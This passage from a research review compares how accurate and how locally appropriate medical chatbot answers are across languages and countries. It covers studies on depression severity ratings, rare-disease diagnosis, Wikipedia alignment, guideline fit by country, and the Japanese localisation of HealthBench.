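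Every model had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5 in both languages, and specialists found no seriously unsafe answers. In each language, the models made four statements that the reference sources contradicted or didn't support. Minor safety omissions appeared in 8 of 216 English answers and 16 of 216 Chinese ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had one such omission in English and five in Chinese. Their Chinese answers also gave patients fewer clear steps to take than their English ones, while Gemini's gave more.

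### Errors that lean one way

Two languages can have similar accuracy scores but different kinds of error. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to rate a person's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe based on a social media post. The posts and the correct ratings came from an English dataset, and the researchers used translation software to produce the Chinese versions.

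GPT-4o chose the right severity level for 44.6% of the posts in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3 for 44.7% and 41.7%. These gaps were small, but both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English, and Qwen3 did so for 46 and 17. The shift was greatest for moderate and severe depression, where underestimating is most dangerous. Someone with severe depression might be slower to seek urgent help if a chatbot treats it as moderate.

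The pattern held when the researchers changed the translation method and removed an instruction that gave the model a role to play. They suspect that Chinese text carries different attitudes to mental illness. Chinese prompts usually produced higher scores on questionnaires that measure stigma. On a scale of shame about seeking psychological help, GPT-4o scored 2.86 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. These results fit the researchers' explanation but don't prove it, because the models could have learned the questionnaire answers and the lower severity ratings separately.

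The correct ratings for the Chinese posts are also uncertain, because they come from the English originals. People in China more often express depression through physical symptoms, according to research that Xu and Hu cite, so a Chinese psychiatrist might read a translated post differently from one that a Chinese speaker wrote. To find out whether the models underestimate depression in real Chinese posts, researchers would need clinicians to rate such posts.

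### Ten languages with similar results

The best evidence against a language gap comes from Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*. They turned 4,917 published reports of patients with rare genetic diseases into short case descriptions in ten languages, including Czech, Japanese and Turkish. They asked GPT-4o and Meditron3 for a ranked list of possible diagnoses and compared the lists with the published diagnoses.

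| Share of cases | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first | 19.9% | 16.9% to 20.6% |
| GPT-4o put it in the top three | 27.0% | 25.4% to 28.6% |
| Meditron3 put it in the top three | 20.9% | 19.9% to 24.0% |

Most of these differences are small, and English was not the best language for either model. Given the number of cases, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Diagnosing rare diseases is also difficult enough that this test could easily have shown a gap between languages, unlike the yes-or-no questions.

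The percentages slightly overstate GPT-4o's accuracy in Japanese, its weakest language, because the researchers left out cases where it failed to give a usable list. There were 247 such cases in Japanese and only one in English. Counting them as failures lowers the Japanese score for a correct first choice from 16.9% to 16.1%.

The study's design also removed much of the difficulty of working in a second language. Each description was a template filled with medical terms that experts had already translated, and the models replied in English, so they didn't have to interpret a worried parent's account in everyday Turkish or explain anything in Turkish. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. The study shows that models can use medical knowledge learned mostly from English text when symptoms are described in another language, but not that patients get equally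 good conversations.

### Comparing an answer with the English one

Clinicians' reference answers often don't exist in several languages, so some researchers compare chatbots' answers across languages instead. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025), Baris Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues asked four models 426 questions about diseases, in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into parts, such as the summary and the advice for particular kinds of patient, and to judge whether each part was consistent with the English version.

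Between 15% and 38% of the summaries were inconsistent with the English ones, depending on the model and language. For the advice about individual circumstances, the range was 60% to 86%. The two OpenAI models were generally more consistent than the two open models, Llama 3 and Command R+.

These percentages are much higher than the error rates in the other studies, but they measure consistency with the English answer rather than accuracy. If the Turkish answer left out a section that the English answer included, GPT-4o counted that section as inconsistent, so a shorter answer could be correct and still be marked down. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was also imperfect, with a kappa of 0.71 in Chinese, 0.66 in Turkish and 0.50 in German.

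Baris Schlicht and colleagues did not assess factual accuracy because they had reference data only in English and German. They say creating the missing data would take medical expertise, and they give depression as an example of a disease whose treatment can vary. Their figures therefore can't show whether the Turkish or the English answers were less accurate.

Baris Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia as the reference in a later paper, *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*. They used a model to write 2,901 questions from facts that appeared in both the English Wikipedia and the Turkish, German, Italian or Chinese edition. They then put the questions to three open models and scored how closely each answer matched the two Wikipedia passages. In every combination of model and language, the answers were closer to the English passage, even when the question was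 not in English. Llama 3.3's answers to the Turkish questions scored 30.9 against the English passage and 27.4 against the Turkish one.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the gap between English and the other languages. The software worked only in English, so the team translated everything else first, which could have lowered the scores for the other editions. The team also kept the highest score when several English passages matched a fact, which gave English more chances to do well. The team describes the result as alignment with Wikipedia, not clinical correctness.

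In a follow-up experiment, adding a translated excerpt from the local Wikipedia page to the prompt raised Llama's score against the Turkish passage from 17 to 79. A model that defaults to English-language information can therefore follow local information when the prompt includes it. Whether it should is a separate question from accuracy, since a difference between languages is not always an error.

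### Why does the gap vary so much?

How much accuracy drops depends mostly on the model. On the same Polish cases, the loss ranged from nothing for GPT-5 to more than a quarter of the available points for Qwen2.5. *HealMed* (2026) found a similar divide in a nine-language test. Five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in better-resourced languages, while Qwen3-32B, the best of the other models, scored 21.7 points lower.

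Model size explains part of the gap between languages, since a larger model can store more and has usually been trained on more text in every language. But size alone doesn't predict the gap. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), had a larger drop in accuracy from English to French than BioMistral, which has 7 billion. BioMistral scored so badly in English that its accuracy had less room to fall. Developers' choice of training languages must also matter, but companies rarely publish enough detail to show how much.

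The usual explanation is that models have less text to learn from in some languages, and Jin and colleagues offered it for the gap they found. English accounts for about 43% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for training, while German accounts for 5.4% and Czech for 1.0%. Medical text is probably even more concentrated in English. The results for Llama fit this explanation. Meta officially supports French but not Polish in Llama 3.1, and Llama models lost much more accuracy in Polish than in French.

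A shortage of text in a language can't fully explain these differences, though. GPT-4o diagnosed rare diseases about as well in Czech as in Chinese, and it underestimated depression in Chinese even though Chinese text is plentiful. Baris Schlicht and colleagues also checked whether models answered better when the local-language Wikipedia page was longer or contained more facts. The relationship was weak for Turkish, German and Italian and only moderate for Chinese. Models seem to apply much of the medical knowledge they learn in one language when answering in another, so they may need only enough text in a language to understand the question and write a clear answer.

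The accuracy gap between languages also depends on the task. A yes-or-no question requires one fact, which a model can easily carry over from English. For an open answer, the model has to pick out details in the user's description, compare several explanations and express them clearly, and it can make mistakes at each step in a language it handles less well. That would explain why the gaps in Polish were wider for reasoning than for the final diagnosis.

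Most of the tests also use translated questions, which are tidier than what people type. The question about mild depression names the diagnosis, as would its Chinese translation. A Chinese speaker with the condition might instead describe poor sleep, headaches or tiredness, and the chatbot would have to recognize possible depression. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translated questions may not resemble those that Chinese speakers naturally ask. If chatbots handle natural questions less well than translated ones, these tests understate the gap between languages.

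Finally, differences between graders can produce a gap between languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on *HealthBench* conversations in six languages, and both scored worst in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English, 0.68 in Swahili and 0.69 in Korean. But GPT-5.5 graded the English answers and pairs of medical experts graded the others, so a stricter grader could explain the entire difference. The experiment also used only 30 conversations. To compare languages fairly, testers need bilingual clinicians who apply the same criteria to both sets of answers, as Wu and colleagues had.

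### What each study used as its standard

The studies differ most in what counted as a correct answer, and this determines what their results can show.

| Study | Languages and material | Models | Reference standard | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2,070 questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi | GPT-3.5, MedAlpaca | Answers from health websites and drug references | Accuracy and completeness, mostly as judged by GPT-3.5 |
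| Garg and Fetzer | 1,975 food claims in 21 languages | Seven, from 2024 and 2025 | British and EU registers | Acceptance of true claims |
| Wu and colleagues | 150 yes-or-no questions in English and Chinese | 11 chatbots from 2025 | Expert verdicts from an earlier research project | Accuracy |
| Bazoge and colleagues | 180 cases in French and English | Five, including o3 | Physicians' own diagnoses and reasoning | Accuracy and reasoning |
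| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | 30 cases in Polish and English | Six, including GPT-5 | Physicians' rubrics | Accuracy and reasoning |
| Cao and colleagues | 36 patient questions in English and Chinese | Six, from 2026 | Specialists' lists of key points from guidelines | Accuracy, safety and usefulness |
| Xu and Hu | Social media posts in English and Chinese | GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B | Severity ratings from an English dataset | Agreement with those ratings |
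| Chimirri and colleagues | 4,917 cases in ten languages | GPT-4o, Meditron3 | Diagnoses in published reports | Accuracy of diagnosis |
| Baris Schlicht and colleagues | 426 questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese | Four, including GPT-4o | The same model's English answer | Consistency with English |
| Baris Schlicht and colleagues | 2,901 questions, each in English and one of four other languages | Three open models | Wikipedia passages | Similarity to Wikipedia |

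Clinicians prepared a reference standard specifically for the test in only three of the ten studies, those in French (180 items), Polish (30) and Chinese (36). These studies are small partly because physicians had to read every answer. The Polish team needed 720 ratings for its 30 cases. The larger studies reused existing standards, which made them cheaper but less suited to questions from patients.

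Reused expert verdicts can also be out of date. Those that Wu and colleagues used came from question sets dated 2019, 2021 and 2022, and the team didn't check them against current evidence. If the correct answer to a question has changed since then, an up-to-date chatbot would lose marks in both languages. The comparison between English and Chinese might still be fair, but the scores would be too low.

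All three tests with purpose-built standards used the same standard for both languages. This approach suits diagnosing a disease, but is less suitable for advice on treating a hip condition.

### Do the older gaps hold for the newest models?

Chatbots' health answers are now mostly about equally accurate across widely used languages. In the French study, the gap between languages for OpenAI's models shrank from 2.7% of the maximum score for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.4% for o3 on the same cases. GPT-5 did equally well in Polish and English, and Cao and colleagues found no meaningful gap in accuracy for six models from 2026. A claim such as "ChatGPT is less accurate in Chinese" should therefore include the model and date, and results from GPT-3.5 don't support it for today's models.

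The older gaps still matter to people who use weaker models, including many that hospitals and developers can run on their own computers. The open models in the Polish test were available as recently as January 2026. For a model that does much better in English, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues suggest that translating the question into English first might help, but they note that translation can add errors, delays and privacy risks. Translation could also make the advice less local. In the Wikipedia study, answers to questions asked in English usually matched the page in the user's own language less closely.

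Chatbots' answers may still differ between languages in other ways after they become equally accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol was as accurate in Chinese as in English, but its Chinese answers scored 50% on a checklist of good patient information, compared with 60% in English. A correct answer is less useful to a user if it lacks clear next steps.

Results are least certain for languages with less text online. The *HealMed* figures suggest that the best models still score a few points lower in languages such as Swahili and Zulu on multiple-choice questions and similar short tasks. None of the three tests for which clinicians prepared their own standard includes Hindi, the language in which GPT-3.5 did worst.

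## Should the answer follow the user's language or the user's country?

GPT-3.5 gave worse health answers in Hindi than in English, and everyone could agree that this was a fault. A chatbot that gives good but different answers in two languages is harder to judge. If it tells an English speaker that an antidepressant is a reasonable first treatment for mild depression, but tells a German speaker to try guided self-help first, some researchers would record an error and others would say it had answered appropriately.

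Bui and colleagues reviewed the research on multilingual medical AI and found both views in it. They call the first consistency and the second adaptation.

### The case for one answer in every language

Supporters of consistency point out that a drug works the same way in a Hindi speaker's body as in an English speaker's. If a chatbot's Hindi answer contradicts its English one, at least one is probably wrong, and someone may be harmed because of the language they speak. Jin and colleagues, who ran the GPT-3.5 test, took this view and warned that incorrect or incomplete health information can threaten lives. The developers of Apollo, a multilingual medical model, wrote that medical knowledge may be "language-neutral to a significant extent", though they accepted that local knowledge also matters.

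Consistency is also a matter of fairness, because two people with the same illness shouldn't get different care for reasons unrelated to it. Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, added cultural details to medical exam questions, such as a patient's Ramadan fast or a traditional festival. A clinician confirmed that the correct answers stayed the same, but the models' accuracy fell. No guideline could justify that drop, or the difference Xu and Hu reported, in which models rated the same posts as less severely depressed in Chinese than in English.

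### The case for adapting the answer

Supporters of adaptation reply that health advice covers which treatment to try first, where to get it and what it costs, as well as facts about the body. A perfectly translated answer can be wrong about all three for the person reading it. People also differ in how they understand illness and who helps them make decisions. Bui and colleagues describe workshops in Latin America where citizens and health professionals said that culturally appropriate advice has to take account of money, distance and family as well as language.

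An Indian study shows how a test can penalise local answers. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) examined Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that a Mumbai charity built to answer women's questions about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244 of the 330 HealthBench questions it was given. HealthBench's automatic grader scored the answers consistently low, although local health providers had rated several of them highly. Two reviewers then read the answers alongside the rubrics.

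| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric required |
|---|---|---|
| Can I breastfeed in public? | No law in India forbids it, and a shawl gives privacy | American legal protections and differences between countries |
| Which fish can I eat while pregnant? | Low-mercury Indian fish such as rohu and katla, cooked thoroughly | Lists of fish based mainly on the American market |
| What does it cost to have an IUD (a contraceptive coil) inserted? | Free in government hospitals, with varying private fees | American insurance cover and a price range in dollars |
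| What can I take for depression after childbirth? | Herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor | Examples of medicines, such as sertraline |

The IUD example is the most convincing, since a price in dollars is useless to a woman in Mumbai. The breastfeeding example is less clear-cut. The user hadn't named a country, so it was reasonable to expect a general chatbot to mention that laws vary, but a chatbot that serves only Mumbai wouldn't need to.

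The childbirth example is the weakest. The user had been crying every day since giving birth two weeks earlier and asked for medicines. Sertraline is a prescription drug in India, as it is in the United States, and she would benefit from knowing that a doctor could prescribe something effective. Dey and colleagues reply that they designed the chatbot not to suggest medication, which is sensible but doesn't make the rubric's criterion purely Western.

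The reviewers were co-authors of the paper, and two of the other authors work for the charity. The study relies on seven such examples, so it shows that local answers can lose marks unfairly but not how often they do.

### Local guidelines and local customs

Some supporters of adaptation go further and argue that a chatbot should reflect local medical traditions. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that about 80% of Africa's population relies on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. They collected more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries and kept only those that met WHO guidelines on traditional medicine and that published research had found to be about as safe and effective as a conventional treatment.

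The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about patients in a named country and gave them to five open medical models. Each question offered two herbal and two conventional treatments. In a second task, they measured whether a model was more likely to name a given herbal treatment or a given conventional one. Without examples in the prompt, the models defaulted to conventional treatments. Adding examples or instructions could reduce this tendency.

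Nimo and colleagues count a preference for conventional treatment as cultural bias, a judgment that is hard to accept for dangerous illnesses. Their first example is a question about malaria in Nigeria, and the adapted answer mentions bitter leaf, a widely used plant remedy. WHO recommends artemisinin-based drug combinations for the most common dangerous form of malaria, which can kill within days if untreated. A good answer might mention bitter leaf, because the user may already be taking it, but it should also tell the user to get tested and get effective drugs quickly.

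"Local" advice can therefore follow a country's clinical guidelines or its customs. A Nigerian doctor following national guidance would prescribe the drugs, while a neighbour might suggest the leaves. An answer can follow the guidelines without endorsing every custom, and many people who favour country-specific advice probably want only the guidelines.

### What 348 professionals chose

In September 2026 Bui and colleagues published a survey of 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States who worked in medicine, language technology or anthropology. The researchers told respondents that automated systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently depending on the language, and asked which of two opinions they were more inclined to support.

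One view was that language "should not influence the answer", which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. A second view was that "language is part of cultural identity", which brings different ideas of illness, healing and health, so the answer should refer to the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to.

| Group | Respondents | Chose adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Germany | 60 | 35% |
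| Medicine, Spain | 57 | 47% |
| Medicine, United States | 53 | 57% |
| Language technology, all three countries | 121 | 39% on average |
| Anthropology, all three countries | 57 | 81% on average, and at least 75% in each country |

Anthropologists clearly favoured adaptation. Among medical respondents, only the Germans had a majority too large to put down to chance. The American majority, 57%, was about 30 of 53 people, which could easily happen if opinion were evenly split. The gap between the Americans and the Germans was statistically significant.

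Bui and colleagues suggest that American clinicians are more aware of cultural differences. To check, they counted medical papers on culture from each country and found the same ranking, with the United States first, Spain second and Germany third. But with only three countries, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The medical group also included people who weren't doctors, some with vocational qualifications and some who hadn't yet graduated. The team recruited partly through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Every respondent was a citizen of, or worked in, one of three wealthy Western countries, so the survey can't show what clinicians in India or Nigeria think.

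The forced choice is a bigger limitation. Someone who supports adaptation can also believe that answers should rest on science, because national guidelines do. Neither option mentions the country where the user lives. A doctor in Berlin, for example, might give a Turkish-speaking patient German medical advice in Turkish. The first option ignores the local guidelines she would follow, and the second would have her refer to Turkish medical practice.

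The optional comments suggest that some respondents noticed the problem. Of the 44 relevant comments, 13 said that the medical content should stay the same but the way it is communicated could change. Eight pointed out that language and culture are different, and seven warned that adaptation could introduce harmful bias. The researchers assigned "other" replies to one of the two positions where possible and dropped the rest, which were under 5%.

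Bui and colleagues then tested whether language models could stand in for the people surveyed. They told 11 open models to answer as a medical professional, a language technology researcher or an anthropologist in each of the three countries. When asked in English, the models chose consistency 84% of the time in the medical role, against 54% of real medical respondents, and 80% of the time in the language technology role, against 61%. Their answers in the anthropologist role were close to those of real anthropologists, but the models did not reproduce the difference between American and German medical opinion. A developer who used simulated clinicians to choose between the two positions would overestimate real clinicians' support for consistency.

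### Why is language a poor guide to country?

Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca, Mexico, or a patient in Buenos Aires. These users would need different advice about services and local guidelines. The question could also come from someone in Texas. Health ministries in Spanish-speaking countries can also disagree, as Chile's and Colombia's did about older antidepressants.

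A chatbot that guesses the country from the language tends to favour large, rich countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions with answers that vary by place, such as the legal drinking age, in 12 languages without naming a country. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, though it matched the local answer only 26% of the time. In Spanish, the answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States came up too often, and those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. The questions were general rather than medical, but there is no obvious reason a model would guess better about health.

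Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, asked Gemini 3.5 Flash what a 38-year-old should do about a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea. He wrote the question in six languages and ran each version 30 times, first without a location and then with a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

| Language | Advised an emergency room, no location given | Advised an emergency room, patient in the United States |
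|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language, so it seemed to understand them in each one. When Wong wrote in English but placed the patient in Tokyo, the emergency room figure fell from 30% to 7%, and for Mumbai it fell to zero. He concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits. If so, a Hindi speaker in San Francisco would get advice suited to India.

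That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the language mattered only as a clue to the country, the figures in the last column should be about equal, because the model was told that every patient was in the United States, but they range from 40% to 97%. The test also covered only one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctors judged which advice was right.

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, tested the effects of language and country separately. They used a message suggesting mild depression, from a friend who had no energy and couldn't concentrate. They wrote it in English or Chinese, told the model to respond like someone from China or the United States, and asked how likely it would be to recommend a therapist, on a scale from 0 to 100.

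ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were both less inclined to suggest professional help in Chinese than in English, whichever country the researchers named. ChatGPT-4o's average score for suggesting help was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the country made no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 70 in English and 46 in Chinese, and its score was also higher for the United States (65) than for China (52). Even with an American background, DeepSeek's score was 17 points lower in Chinese than in English. The models were playing a friend, which may differ from how they advise a patient, and both are now old.

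A user's language can still give a chatbot useful information about how people describe an illness. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, cite a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression came to the doctor with physical symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. They asked five models to choose the symptoms that people with depression from six countries would have. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 test conditions reproduced the pattern that clinicians have documented. Writing the prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi helped in half of the conditions, but the overall change was too small to distinguish from chance.

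A chatbot may need to use language and country for different purposes. If a Chinese speaker in Leeds describes her symptoms, her language could help the chatbot interpret them, while her location should determine which services it suggests.

### How well does the advice fit the country?

Two studies asked chatbots the same questions from several countries and got seemingly opposite results. In *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot 44 questions that parents ask about autism. They asked in English from the United States, England and Türkiye, and in Turkish from Türkiye. Autism specialists on the team scored the answers from 1 to 4, averaging correctness, clarity and conciseness.

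Location had little effect, with every average in English between 3.63 and 3.97. Language mattered more. In Türkiye, Copilot averaged 3.68 in English and 3.30 in Turkish, while ChatGPT's average fell much less.

In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4.5 about bowel cancer screening and follow-up for 54 invented patients. Colleagues in Canada, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom entered the same questions in English in April 2025, and the team compared the answers with each country's guidance.

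| Country | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 34 (63%) | 15 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 30 (56%) | 17 | 7 |
| Canada | 27 (50%) | 23 | 4 |
| Romania | 22 (41%) | 32 | 0 |

This time language hardly mattered. ChatGPT got 35 cases fully right in Italian and 34 in English, and 22 in both Romanian and English.

The choice of standard probably explains much of the contrast. Rakap and colleagues scored scientific accuracy, which is the same everywhere, so their test could detect inaccurate answers in Turkish but not advice that didn't suit Türkiye. Zeng and colleagues could detect unsuitable advice because they used a separate standard for each country. Their ranking of countries is less reliable, though, because Italy and Romania had no guideline covering every case. Surgeons there judged the answers by accepted practice, and a lenient panel could have put Italy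 first.

The best evidence of a gap between countries comes from a test that covers only points on which guidance differs. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, on 82 topics. A model identified the differences and turned them into 731 patient cases, each with an American and an international answer key. The team, mostly at Google, then tested seven Gemini models.

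On average, the models followed the guidance 11.1 percentage points more often in the American cases than in the international ones. Letting them search the web raised the international score by 4.2 points. Giving them the matching edition of the guidance raised it by 18.9 points and cut the gap to 5.4, while giving them the wrong edition sharply lowered their scores on both sets of cases.

Some answers mentioned the NHS or told patients to call 999 but applied criteria more typical of American practice. A user in Leeds who saw these familiar references would have little reason to doubt the rest of the answer. The international edition also combines guidance from several regions, so a good score on it doesn't show that the advice is right for any one country.

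### Sorting the questions

The two positions conflict less once testers separate questions that have the same answer everywhere from those whose answer depends on the country. Answers about how sertraline works should be consistent across languages, while answers about the age at which bowel cancer screening starts should agree with local guidance (usually 45 in the United States and 50 in England).

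Bui and colleagues found no test that distinguished the user's language from the user's country. Bergamaschi and colleagues have since shown one way to start, by comparing guidelines from different places and marking where they differ. A model can draft the list of differences, but clinicians still need to check it.

Many questions contain both kinds of content, so it works better to sort the individual criteria in a rubric than to sort whole questions. Here is a rubric with made-up weights for someone in Leeds who asks about an antidepressant for mild depression.

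| Criterion | Points | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Asks or warns about past episodes of mania | 5 | Universal |
| Explains that antidepressants take weeks to work | 3 | Universal |
| Suggests guided self-help or a talking therapy before an antidepressant | 4 | Country-dependent |
| Says how to reach a local service | 3 | Country-dependent |

Suppose chatbot A gives a sound answer for the United States. It earns all 8 universal points and none of the 7 country-dependent ones, for 8 out of 15, or 53%. Chatbot B gives good advice for England but omits the mania warning and the delay, so it earns 7 out of 15, or 47%. The totals are close, but A lacks guidance for England and B lacks a safety warning. Reporting the two types of points separately, as 100% and 0% for A and 0% and 100% for B, would show a developer what to fix.

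Some criteria are hard to classify as universal or local. The advice to avoid high-mercury fish during pregnancy applies everywhere, but which fish to list depends on what local markets sell. The headache in Wong's test needs prompt medical attention anywhere, but whether the patient should go to an emergency room or a same-day clinic depends on the health system. A rubric can split each of these into a universal criterion and a local one.

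People who move between countries are a harder problem. A Romanian engineer on a six-month contract in London, who had a polyp removed in Cluj, might ask when his next colonoscopy is due. His surgeon may have given him one date, and British guidance may suggest another. No single country's answer key covers him, and the best reply would probably tell him to follow his surgeon's plan for now and ask a British doctor to review it.

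### What should a chatbot do when it doesn't know the country?

Most people don't mention their country when they ask a health question. A chatbot could assume the user is in the United States, which the mental health audit suggested is roughly what models do now. It could guess the country from the language, but that has the problems described above. It could also list the rules for several countries, but that makes answers longer and can confuse people. In the LocQA test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, models gave the right local answer but unnecessarily added the American one in 17.5% of responses.

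Wong suggests asking the user where they are, as a doctor in an unfamiliar place would. This makes sense when the answer depends on location, but otherwise it wastes the user's time. In an emergency, asking first could be dangerous, so a chatbot should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call the local emergency number at once and ask any questions afterward.

For the question about mild depression, a chatbot could begin with the advice that applies everywhere, then say that the usual first treatment varies between countries and ask which country the user is in. If the user doesn't want to say, it can describe the options and recommend asking a local doctor or pharmacist. If it assumes a country, it should name the country, so that a reader in Bogotá can see that the advice was meant for Spain.

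A chatbot built for one place can also decline questions about other places. Myna Bolo left 86 of the 330 HealthBench questions unanswered, some because they mentioned places outside its knowledge, such as Egypt or Germany, and others because they needed expert knowledge. This reduced its coverage but avoided giving advice meant for India to users in other countries.

Testers could ask each country-dependent question twice, once naming a country and once not. When no country is named, the chatbot would earn points for asking which country applies or stating the one it assumed. Dey and colleagues propose something similar for HealthBench. They would keep the test and add checks labelled with a region and a date.

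### Which approach serves patients better?

Nobody has shown whether consistency or adaptation leads to better health. Bui and colleagues found that researchers on both sides had compared answers with a standard but had not followed the people who read them. Dey and colleagues didn't measure how well Myna Bolo's answers served the women who received them. Rakap and colleagues say they didn't study whether the answers influenced families' decisions.

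A randomised trial could settle part of the question if it recruited people whose language and country would lead to different advice, such as Turkish speakers in Germany or Spanish speakers in Texas. A trial of German speakers in Leipzig would reveal little, because following the language or the country would give them much the same answer.

Researchers could recruit Turkish speakers in Germany who have symptoms of mild depression and randomly assign them to one of three chatbots, all answering in Turkish. The first would give internationally agreed advice. The second would follow Turkish guidelines and describe Turkish services. The third would follow German guidelines and explain how to get help in Germany. All three would include the same safety warnings, which clinicians would check beforehand.

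The researchers could use depression symptoms after 12 weeks as the main outcome, and also record whether participants had found help, what it had cost them and whether they had come to any harm. Agreement with German guidelines should not be the main outcome, because the third chatbot's design would guarantee it the best score. If 40% of one group and 50% of another recovered, the trial would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to compare all three groups reliably.

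The trial could show whether local content helps people more than a clear answer in their own language does. A fourth group could receive the German advice in German, which would separate the benefit of the language from that of the content. The trial would not show what works for malaria in Nigeria or for pregnancy advice in Mumbai.

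## What goes wrong when an English medical test is translated?

Clinicians take a long time to write a good medical test, so researchers who want to check chatbots in Japanese or Portuguese often start from an English one. Software can translate the words in minutes, but the scoring criteria may still be based on another country's drugs, services and emergency numbers. A chatbot can then lose points for correct local advice, as the Indian chatbot Myna Bolo did.

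### Four ways to make the test

Suppose an English rubric for the question about mild depression gives 5 points for mentioning 988, the American crisis line, to someone with suicidal thoughts. A team that wants to use the rubric in Japan has four options.

| Method | What happens to the 988 criterion | What the method keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Japanese words, American number | Every question, criterion and weight | Any check on the wording, and fit with local care |
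| Translation corrected by clinicians | Better Japanese, American number | Every question, criterion and weight, in accurate language | Fit with local care |
| Localisation | A Japanese helpline replaces 988 | The situations and the purpose of most criteria | Direct comparison with English scores |
| New questions from national sources | It survives only if a Japanese source makes a similar point | Agreement with national guidance | Any questions in common with the English test |

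The clinicians in the second row leave 988, the US crisis line, unchanged because their job is to make the Japanese match the English. Even an excellent translation can therefore be wrong for Japan.

### A first attempt in Japanese

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and graded Japanese answers against the English criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with OpenAI's published score of 0.479 on the original conversations.

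Some of the lost points had little to do with medicine. When a user with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, the Japanese answer recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The grader failed it on a criterion that listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt as sources of protein. The criterion also called for advice to eat more protein to feel full, and the grader found none in the answer, so the choice of foods may not be why it failed.

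The team then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify what would need to change for Japan. It classified 17% of the conversations and 61% of the rubrics as needing adaptation or unusable. Hisada and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of criteria, but their counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations. The 61% therefore seems to be the share of rubrics with anything to change.

No clinician checked Gemini's judgments, and clinicians might not have agreed with each other about them. In a later Japanese project, two physicians estimated how much work each of 80 rubrics needed, and their estimates matched for only 43.

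Most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, so someone has to read them one by one. Searching for and replacing a few American terms won't fix the problem.

### How physicians adapted 79 consultations

Hisada's group did this for part of HealthBench in *JHealthBench-L*, released with the company Ubie in November 2026. The group used only consultations with patients and the public, because these depend most on local services. Eight licensed Japanese physicians took part.

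| Stage | Who did the work | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Translation | GPT-5.5 | Translated the conversations and criteria, and sorted them by specialty |
| 2. Drafting and revision | GPT-5.5, then one of five specialists | The model proposed a Japanese version of each item and cited Japanese sources. The specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted it |
| 3. Independent review | Two other physicians for each case | Checked each item without knowing who had written it, and judged whether a chatbot's answer met each criterion |
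| 4. Adjudication | The researchers, including physicians | Settled every objection and every conflicting verdict |

The team dropped one case because the user wanted a French translation, a request that makes no sense to localise. That left 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria.

The specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the results. They objected to 14.1% of the criteria for which the specialist had kept the plain translation, compared with 5.0% of those that came from the model's drafts.

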